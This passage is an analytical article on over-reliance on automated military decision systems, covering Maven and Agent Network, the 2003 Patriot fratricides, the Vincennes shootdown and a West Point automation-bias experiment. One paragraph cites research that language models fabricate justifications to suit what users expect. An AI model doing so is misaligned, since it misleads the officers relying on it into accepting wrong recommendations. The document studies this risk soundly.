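# Over-reliance on automated decision systems in war: failures in battle, predictable strategies and loss of skill

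## What armed forces automate, and how dependence can go wrong

Over-reliance on automation means depending on a system more than its accuracy in a given situation justifies. In war, the system may be an air-defence computer that labels an aircraft as hostile, a program that marks buildings for attack, or a language model (software that learns from large bodies of text and writes text on request) that drafts a plan for a headquarters. Personnel may accept a wrong output in combat. An opponent may work out what plans the system tends to produce and prepare for them, which is easier if the opponent uses a similar system. People who leave a task to software for years may lose the skill to notice its errors or to do the task without it.

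The worry is decades older than the current software. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project for shooting down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas objected that programmers would have to build in assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could invalidate on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use.

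### Weapons, recommendations and plans

Some weapons select their own targets. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes munitions that loiter over an area, search for a target and destroy themselves in the strike. People decide whether to rely on such a weapon when they launch it, and after that it may not give them a recommendation to accept or refuse.

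A decision support system analyses information and recommends an identification, a target or a plan, which a person then accepts or rejects. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) defines the term the same way, excluding missile guidance and the control of drone swarms. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining sensor data, identifying targets and managing strikes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), it takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition algorithms then detect and classify objects, with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target.

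Other software drafts courses of action, which are candidate plans stating which forces do what, where and when. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, describes a program that built courses of action in under a minute at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An officer can check a target by comparing the marked building with the video. A plan is harder to check because it rests on many assumptions about fuel, timing and the enemy's reaction, and no single image can show that it is wrong.

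How much trust a system deserves also depends on the task. Probasco and colleagues sort the tasks into awareness, planning and prediction, and note that vendors sell products that cover all three. Even among predictions, a forecast of where a ballistic missile will land deserves more trust than a forecast of an uprising. The first rests on physics and good data, while past uprisings are few and people's intentions must be inferred from what they do and say. Wording also affects trust. People are likely to put more confidence in "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" than in a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, though both may come from the same data.

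### Why forces want them

Commanders receive more information than they can read. They have to combine the position, supply and readiness of their own units with what they know of the enemy's, and all of it keeps changing. Armies have traditionally handled this with a staff, in which each section tracks part of the situation and briefs the commander. The War on the Rocks article points out that each specialty added to a headquarters, such as cyber or space, brings more people whose work the other staff must reconcile with their own.

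Speed is the other main reason to automate. Missile defence leaves little choice, since Parnas was considering a war that would last 30 to 90 minutes. Elsewhere, the argument is that the side that decides sooner can act while the enemy is still responding to its last move. In official statements collected by Probasco and colleagues, Australia's defence scientists expect adversaries who adopt the technology to shorten their decision-making dramatically, and Japan set 2027 as its date for faster decisions through AI. This reasoning can lead both sides to automate even if neither has good evidence that the software decides well.

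Automation can also reduce the size of a headquarters. A smaller staff needs less equipment, emits fewer radio signals and can move more easily, which matters when drones and long-range weapons threaten command posts. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used Maven to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, and Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth put the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Whitworth directed the agency that was then overseeing Maven, so he was not an impartial source. Both figures measure output, not the share of recommendations that were right. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

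Analysts disagree about whether war suits this kind of software. Commercial AI developed with plentiful data, endless repetition and enforceable rules, and *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that war offers little of any of these. Probasco and colleagues cite a review that found few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Kahn is more favourable. She places AI in a line of technologies from mechanical bombsights to satellite-guided bombs, each of which reduced the operator's work and improved precision, and she thinks forces can err by adopting AI too slowly as well as too carelessly. The history of guided weapons supports her on aiming but is much weaker evidence about choosing targets.

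### What is in use by late 2026

Maven began in 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage, and the software company Palantir later turned it into a full command system. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the Pentagon's deputy head ordered the department to make it a formal programme with its own long-term budget line. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it by November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). NATO acquired a version in 2025.

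Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems that personnel had used to analyse data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Using one system is presumably cheaper and less confusing, but it leaves personnel with fewer independent tools to check Maven's output against or to fall back on.

GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon introduced in December 2025, gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models (Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's statement in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used it almost daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives an official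 count from the same week that conflicts with the 1.7 million total, so the figures show only the rough scale of use. So far the portal is mainly for office work, but the Pentagon plans to put the same class of model on its secret and top-secret networks.

Agent Network, launched in June 2026, comes closer to command. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its programs continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The release also says the network does not itself select or strike targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* (2026) lists recommending courses of action among the network's purposes.

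All this comes from officials, who have disclosed more about adoption than about performance. The release on Agent Network gives no error rate, and the officials who announced Maven's user numbers did not say how often officers reject its recommendations. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts were urging the office to share as much with the public as its predecessor had.

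The evidence on China consists mostly of purchase requests and advertisements, which reveal little about what its units use. Probasco and colleagues cite a Chinese army request for decision-making software for battalion and company commanders, and a Chinese firm, StarSee, that offers a system for guiding combat decisions with live intelligence. According to the War on the Rocks article, Chinese procurement documents present such software partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. If so, the officers who most need the software's help would be the least able to check it.

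In 2022, US forces used Maven software to supply target coordinates to Ukrainian forces, Tom's Hardware reports. A gunner who receives only coordinates has to trust the software and the people who reviewed its output, without being able to check either.

### Relying too much, and too little

Over-reliance can describe whole organisations as well as single decisions. A brigade that stops training radio operators because its data link has never failed is over-reliant even before anything goes wrong. Automation bias is a narrower term for the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what the system fails to flag. An artillery officer makes an error of commission by ordering fire on a house because the software marked it as a command post, even though drone video shows children in the yard. Overlooking a column of tanks in plain view because the software did not flag it is an error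 of omission.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice when it is right. Kahn describes a similar case in which a computer flies the aircraft rather than advising the pilot. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer sets the angle of climb better than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who grabbed the stick out of distrust would be making the same mistake as someone who rejects correct advice. Telling people to trust machines less is therefore not a general remedy, and Kahn argues that merely placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security.

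Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the task. For example, a planner who has spent three years editing plans drafted by software may no longer be able to write one when the network goes down, and a lieutenant who joined after the software arrived may never have learned how.

### Why a more accurate system may get less checking

Improving the software can make automation bias worse. If *e* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *L* the harm that a check would prevent and *k* the harm caused by the time the check takes, then checking is worthwhile only while *e* × *L* is greater than *k*. As *e* falls, a sensible officer with a queue of work checks less. Experience also discourages checking, because someone who handles 50 recommendations a week from a system that errs once in 1,000 will go 20 weeks, on average, between errors.

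Suppose, for example, that a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Officers check 90% of the recommendations and catch every error among those, so 10 errors get through. The program then improves until only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, but the officers stop checking. The same number of errors get through as before, and the share of errors that people accept has risen from 10% to 100%. If the officers had still checked half the recommendations, only 5 errors would have got through. Greater accuracy tends to raise automation bias, but whether it raises the number of errors accepted depends on how much less people check.

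This arithmetic holds only if errors are spread evenly, and in war they probably are not. Machine-learning systems tend to fail where conditions differ from those in training. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognise flooded buildings from pictures of Houston and may do badly in Germany or Russia. An enemy can create such conditions on purpose with decoys and false signals. Officers who had stopped checking because the system did well in exercises would then be relying on a figure that no longer applies.

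Language models add another difficulty because they give reasons for their recommendations. Research cited by Probasco and colleagues found that models can fabricate justifications to suit what the user expects, and that misleading explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The War on the Rocks article predicts that the problem will grow as models improve, because a weak assumption can be harder to notice in a more coherent plan. This prediction is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

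### Three claims to test

The simplest claim is that people in battle accept wrong outputs from automated systems. Good evidence would be an inquiry which finds that a crew had contrary information and time to use it, or an experiment in which people decide worse with a system's wrong advice than with no advice. A bad outcome alone is not enough, because someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100, with no sign of trouble, has acted reasonably even if the system turns out to be wrong. The claim is weaker if personnel often overrule the system, or if unaided crews make the same mistakes at the same rate.

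A more speculative claim is that opponents can anticipate a machine's strategy. Game theorists measure this as exploitability, which is how much a player loses, compared with the best result it could guarantee, when the opponent knows its strategy and responds as well as possible. The claim would be stronger if opponents who had studied a system beat it more often than they beat human planners of similar strength, or if separate systems kept producing the same plans, since each side could then use its own software to forecast the other's plans. The claim would be weaker if the software could use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, without making its plans much worse. Human staffs also follow doctrine and habit, so a predictable machine is a new danger only where it is more predictable than they are.

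The last claim is that lost skill makes both of these problems worse. To support it, researchers would have to show that people who have used an aid perform worse without it than comparable people who never had one. They would also have to show that less skilled officers let more wrong outputs through, or take longer to abandon a plan the enemy has anticipated. If a few days' practice each year preserves the skill, the problem is minor and can be solved by scheduling the training. If the system never fails and no human is needed to catch its errors, the skill is not worth keeping, though this would be hard to know in advance, given Parnas's objection about the day of battle.

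## Air defence: the Patriot batteries of 2003 and the cruiser Vincennes in 1988

Air-defence crews used computers that label radar contacts long before current software existed, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards them, killed three coalition airmen. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes, which carried a comparable system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In the best-documented Patriot case, the crew followed a wrong label from the computer. On the Vincennes, the computer correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

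### Three incidents in Iraq

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query asking whether it was friendly, got no reply, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it began its descent. It killed both men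 aboard, whom the ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

Within days, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US F-16. The pilot took the battery for an Iraqi one and attacked its radar, but nobody died. The pilot chose to fire, though Patriot's error prompted that choice.

In April a Patriot misidentified and shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, studied all three incidents. Its full report is secret, according to SpaceNews, and the published summary gives general findings, so the British inquiry provides more detail on how a crew came to fire.

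Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the board also called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. On those figures, 2 of the 11 targets that Patriots destroyed were friendly aircraft. The ratio does not include the friendly aircraft that crews tracked and rightly left alone.

### How the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile

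Patriot classifies a contact by its flight profile and other features, including whether it answers an identification query. The programmers had written very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles to cover the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards its base. The British board of inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

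Broad criteria do most harm when the real threat is rare. Suppose 1 friendly flight in 5,000 has a dead transponder and descends at an angle that fits the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Over 10,000 friendly flights, the computer would raise two false alarms. If the enemy fired one real missile in that time, two of the three missile symbols on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only that the computer had classified 9,998 of the 10,000 flights correctly would trust the symbol far too much.

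An identification friend or foe (IFF) query should have caught the error. In IFF, a ground station or aircraft sends a radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, and the board found no firm evidence that it had answered a query at any point in the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The board also held that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, although loading them would have helped only if the power failure had left Mode 1 working.

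The crew also could not see the wider air picture. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board concluded that, with the wider picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning separately from its battalion, not that the computer fired by itself.

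### Automatic mode, drills and trust

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer ranks the threats and a person must fire, and an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave very little time. The Defense Science Board found that the Army preferred the automatic mode for its speed. The Board criticised the operating philosophy, displays and software as unsuited to the mission, and thought operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

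In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. A person also decided to launch the missile that destroyed the Tornado, so requiring human approval would not have prevented that loss.

The crew's training helps explain why they launched. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board considered this crew fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats, with little about the weapons Iraq had or how to spot false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, which is consistent with that finding. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was the only check they had left, and their training discouraged it. It was also frightening, because a real anti-radiation missile would have reached them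 in the meantime.

John Hawley, who spent decades on how people and automated weapons can work together, thinks that crews in this position cannot usefully supervise the system. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argues that automation changed the operators' job from running an air battle to monitoring a computer that ran one. People are bad at this job because they have to watch a screen for long periods in which nothing goes wrong, then notice a rare error and overrule the machine within seconds. The job also takes more expertise than it appears to, because the crew must know how the computer assigns its labels and when they are likely to be wrong. But the Army trained its crews largely through repeated drills. Kahn and colleagues quote a blunter version of the argument, that a semi-automatic system run by badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". Hawley's account is expert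 judgement rather than experimental evidence, but the British findings on training fit it well.

It is less clear whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that the term applies only where operators had access to evidence that the machine was wrong. They count the Patriot shootdowns as examples because operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. The British summary does not mention any such warning to this crew. Their identification query had gone unanswered, as it would have with a real missile, and they could not see the wider air picture. The Cove points out that the Tornado was flying as one of a pair, which a crew with more time or better training might have found odd. There is good evidence that the Army relied too much on Patriot's classifications, but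 only weak evidence that this crew ignored what they could see.

### What Aegis recorded and what the Vincennes crew believed

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The crew had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield. The flight left 27 minutes behind schedule. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and hard turns to aim another were throwing books and loose equipment around the control room.

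Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry reported in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony, and the two differed on almost every important point.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, and no Mode II | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s |
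| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending in the last minute or so, with heights of 6,000 to 8,000 feet at launch |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |

The transponder error began with a real Mode II reply, probably sent by a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield where the airliner took off. The atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. A sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His instrument did not follow the aircraft. Unless he adjusted it by hand, it kept receiving signals from the original distance, over the airfield. He announced an F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the contact on the large shared screen.

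The investigators could not fully explain the altitude error. Altitude reports to Captain Will Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began calling out, at every pause on the internal voice circuit, that it was descending, though his console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed these reports on without checking his own console, which would also have shown the climb. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude.

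Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit this belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". According to the report, he may instead have simply misread his console and confused altitude with range, which was falling as the aircraft approached.

In the same room, the sailors radioing warnings to the aircraft read out its correct altitude from Aegis, giving 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet over about three minutes. One officer noticed the climb and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, one crew member took it for a pilgrim flight. Another judged that it was no threat, partly because an F-14 could do little against ships and because the aircraft gave off no radar signals.

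The reuse of track numbers on the data link between ships may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then adopted 4131 after Sides reported it under that number. A British warship then used 4474 for a different aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the false speed that the crew reported. The investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have read data under the old number. That mistake could explain the reported speed but not the reported descent, since the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

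Rogers had under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had permission to engage at 20 miles but held back, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. It did not answer the warnings. He turned the firing key when it was about 10 miles away, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending. Two missiles destroyed it at 13,500 feet.

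### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Aegis showed the aircraft climbing after take-off but did not classify it as civilian. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and did both, but the Navy's record supports only their claim about the climb. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The Mode III code did not establish that the aircraft was civilian either, because military aircraft can also use Mode III.

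The ship's displays showed the wrong identity for the contact, which began as "unidentified assumed hostile" and became an F-14 when the crew entered that label. Trusting the label would have made someone more inclined to fire, although the altitude on a console would have given anyone who trusted it a reason to hesitate. The crew misattributed one machine reading and failed to consult another, but they had no correct advice from Aegis to reject, so the Vincennes is an awkward example of algorithm aversion.

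The senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had settled the issue. An unidentified aircraft closing on the ship without answering would have looked like a threat even without that report, and it could have attacked from 13,000 feet.

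The tapes are much stronger evidence than any of these judgements, which the military made about its own officers' conduct. The tapes also contradicted the military's first public statements. Crowe had initially told reporters that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, and the investigation found both claims false.

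### Testing the comparison between Army and Navy

In a study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis to show how an organisation influences its crews' reliance on automation. Both systems offer a similar range of settings, from identification by hand to firing without human action. According to the study, the Army made automatic operation the default and taught crews to trust it, while the Navy had several sailors judge each contact and taught them that parts of the equipment could fail. The study calls the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human, and notes that neither prevented disaster.

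The settings on the Vincennes lend this some support. One of the ship's automatic rules labelled an unknown contact an assumed enemy only if it was flying above 55,000 feet and at 1,150 knots or more, far higher and faster than any airliner can fly. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, by contrast, were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The people who set such limits decide how often crews see false alarms.

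The contrast in doctrine is weaker than it looks. Both services had given their crews a default that leaned towards treating contacts as hostile. Under the Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, sailors are to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, and the Patriot crew made much the same inference about the Tornado. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the Vincennes. In 1988, US guidance was for ships in the Gulf to treat every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

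The cases also do not show that organisation matters more than the machine. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado whatever the Army's doctrine, and a display showing Rogers that the aircraft was climbing might have exposed the false reports. The evidence is one Aegis disaster and a few Patriot incidents, 15 years apart and against different threats, so nobody can separate the effect of doctrine from that of other factors. A better test would compare the same system on the same mission under different operating rules, counting both the friendly aircraft that crews engaged and the real attacks that they missed.

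A count of air-defence failures should include missed attacks, because human control also carries risks. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a study by a US Navy commander, describes a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system is set to require an operator's permission to fire, as was standard in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship before the crew can respond. Because the scenario is fictional, it doesn't show how likely such a loss is, but it explains why a navy might want automatic firing switched on in some situations.

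### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and said that nobody would be disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe proposed that the large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending, which would have made it easier to rely on Aegis when it was right. He also wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm any important report that arrived just before the captain fired. Crist promised to correct the guidance on tracks from Iran.

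The Army moved towards relying less on Patriot's automation. A 2003 briefing advised units to operate the system manually, set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft and avoid leaving batteries cut off from the wider force, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying these out by May 2004.

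The Army knew about the identification problem before the war. Its briefing acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises and tests in the region. The Defense Science Board, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, called the failure "not exactly a surprise" and was "puzzled" that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

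## An experiment with West Point cadets

Inquiries into the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns explained how particular crews came to fire, but a few disasters cannot show how often people follow a wrong label. To measure that, researchers have to give many people the same task, include some deliberately wrong advice and count the mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that educates future US Army officers, and 702 members of the public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The paper treats this as some evidence that military education can reduce automation bias, but the researchers did not train anyone to handle AI advice, so the difference could have other causes.

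### How the experiment worked

Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. They had a guide to three features: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten trials, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In the five easier trials, they could still see enough to work out the answer.

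After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the teammate an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. In about one in nine trials, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance and used no real AI.

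About half the recommendations were wrong, so on a question with two possible answers, the adviser was no more accurate than random guessing. Participants did not know this, and the description of the adviser's testing was unrelated to its accuracy. The paper concludes that cadets had "better calibrated trust" than the public, but calibration means trusting an adviser in proportion to its accuracy, and all the advisers were equally inaccurate. The experiment is better evidence of how readily people give up their own answer when an adviser contradicts it.

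### What the cadets and the public did

The main results come from the easier trials with AI advice, because participants in those trials could have checked the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's predicted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

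The predicted rates are about twice the observed ones because they cover only trials in which the advice was wrong. The observed 3.9% for cadets is a share of all 516 trials, including those with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. If the advice was wrong in half of the trials, cadets followed the wrong advice in 20 of 258, or 7.8%, which is close to the model's figure. The same calculation for the public gives 18%.

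The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, opinions of AI and background in AI. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. Twenty mistakes is a small number to draw conclusions from, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Even the 8.3% figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, cadets would have had a right answer in about 199 of the trials with wrong advice and abandoned it in 20 of them, or 10%. The public would have abandoned a right answer in 143 of about 414 trials, or 35%. These figures are rough because the timed trials were harder than the practice, but they suggest that the published rates understate the cadets'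 advantage.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 of these trials, so 229 rejections would mean that they refused it 89% of the time. More likely, most of them had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer, which is not algorithm aversion. The paper concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that cadets were no less prone to it than the public, but the counts support neither conclusion if they include people who agreed with the advice from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

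In a questionnaire after the trials, cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but also more wary of it. Cadets who found it exciting outnumbered those who did not by 79.5 percentage points, compared with 61.6 among the public. But the public agreed on balance, by 26.6 points, that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets disagreed by 6.9 points.

The paper also reports that cadets took more notice than the public of whether the adviser had been well tested. That would be a useful habit, but the finding depends on how often people changed their answers. The paper's tables and text give different rates for this, so the finding needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

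### Whether training explains the difference

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, goes beyond what the experiment showed. To show that training works, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others, or test the same cadets before and after a course. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the paper and former Pentagon official, more cautiously told Defense One that the result suggests such training "could be effective", and that the cadets' education is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

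The two groups differed in many ways besides their education. Researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. But people who have seen chatbots confidently give wrong answers may react differently to the words "AI algorithm", even if they know little about how AI works. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for nationality.

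The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets to take the survey, and 45% completed it in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Despite the small bonus, cadets who volunteer for a military identification task may try harder at it than members of the public who answer a survey.

The cadets were better than the public at telling friend from enemy. In practice, the public was right 52% of the time, even with clear pictures and no time limit. Guessing would have been right half the time, so many of them had barely grasped the task. Someone who is guessing is sensible to take advice from an adviser they believe has been trained, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias among the public may have been reasonable. The model's adjustment for practice scores should deal with part of this problem, but five pictures are a crude measure of anyone's skill.

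The paper attributes the cadets' lower tendency to follow wrong advice to their greater knowledge of AI. In a short quiz, 14% of cadets answered both questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of people in the original public survey. But once the statistical model accounted for who was a cadet, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The difference may instead have come from the cadets' general military education, the academy's selection of applicants or effort.

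It is also unclear whether the advantage would last in a real command post. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody was tired or responsible for a death. Nobody feared an incoming missile, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado. The survey's design could not detect errors of omission.

Ten trials were also too few for anyone to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

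### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

The public sample came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the same aircraft task to test a theory that draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate how much they know. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much because they have heard what it can do but not how it fails, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserves.

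The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining quiz answers, experience with programming and AI tools, and exposure to AI through news or acquaintances. According to their model, people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the highest score. The researchers interpret this as aversion to AI in the first group, automation bias in the second and better judgement in the third.

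The curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The share of changes that were improvements is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which is consistent with better judgement.

Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, and nobody scored above about 0.9 on the overall 0-to-1 scale. The published coefficients give a 16% chance only at a score of 1. At 0.9 they give about 19%, close to the 20% for people with no background.

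Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets are further along the curve, towards good calibration, but this depends on where reliance peaks. The cadets' average score was 0.41, on a slightly different version of the scale. The raw averages in the nine-country survey peak at a little over 0.2, which would put cadets well past the point of greatest reliance, but the fitted model peaks at about 0.42, which would put them right at it. If the theory is correct, a short course could do harm by giving officers who distrust AI just enough knowledge to become overconfident in it.

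Skill at the task also made a difference. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got none right. Teaching officers to recognise aircraft may therefore help them resist an AI's wrong identifications as much as teaching them about AI does.

### The Wharton experiments

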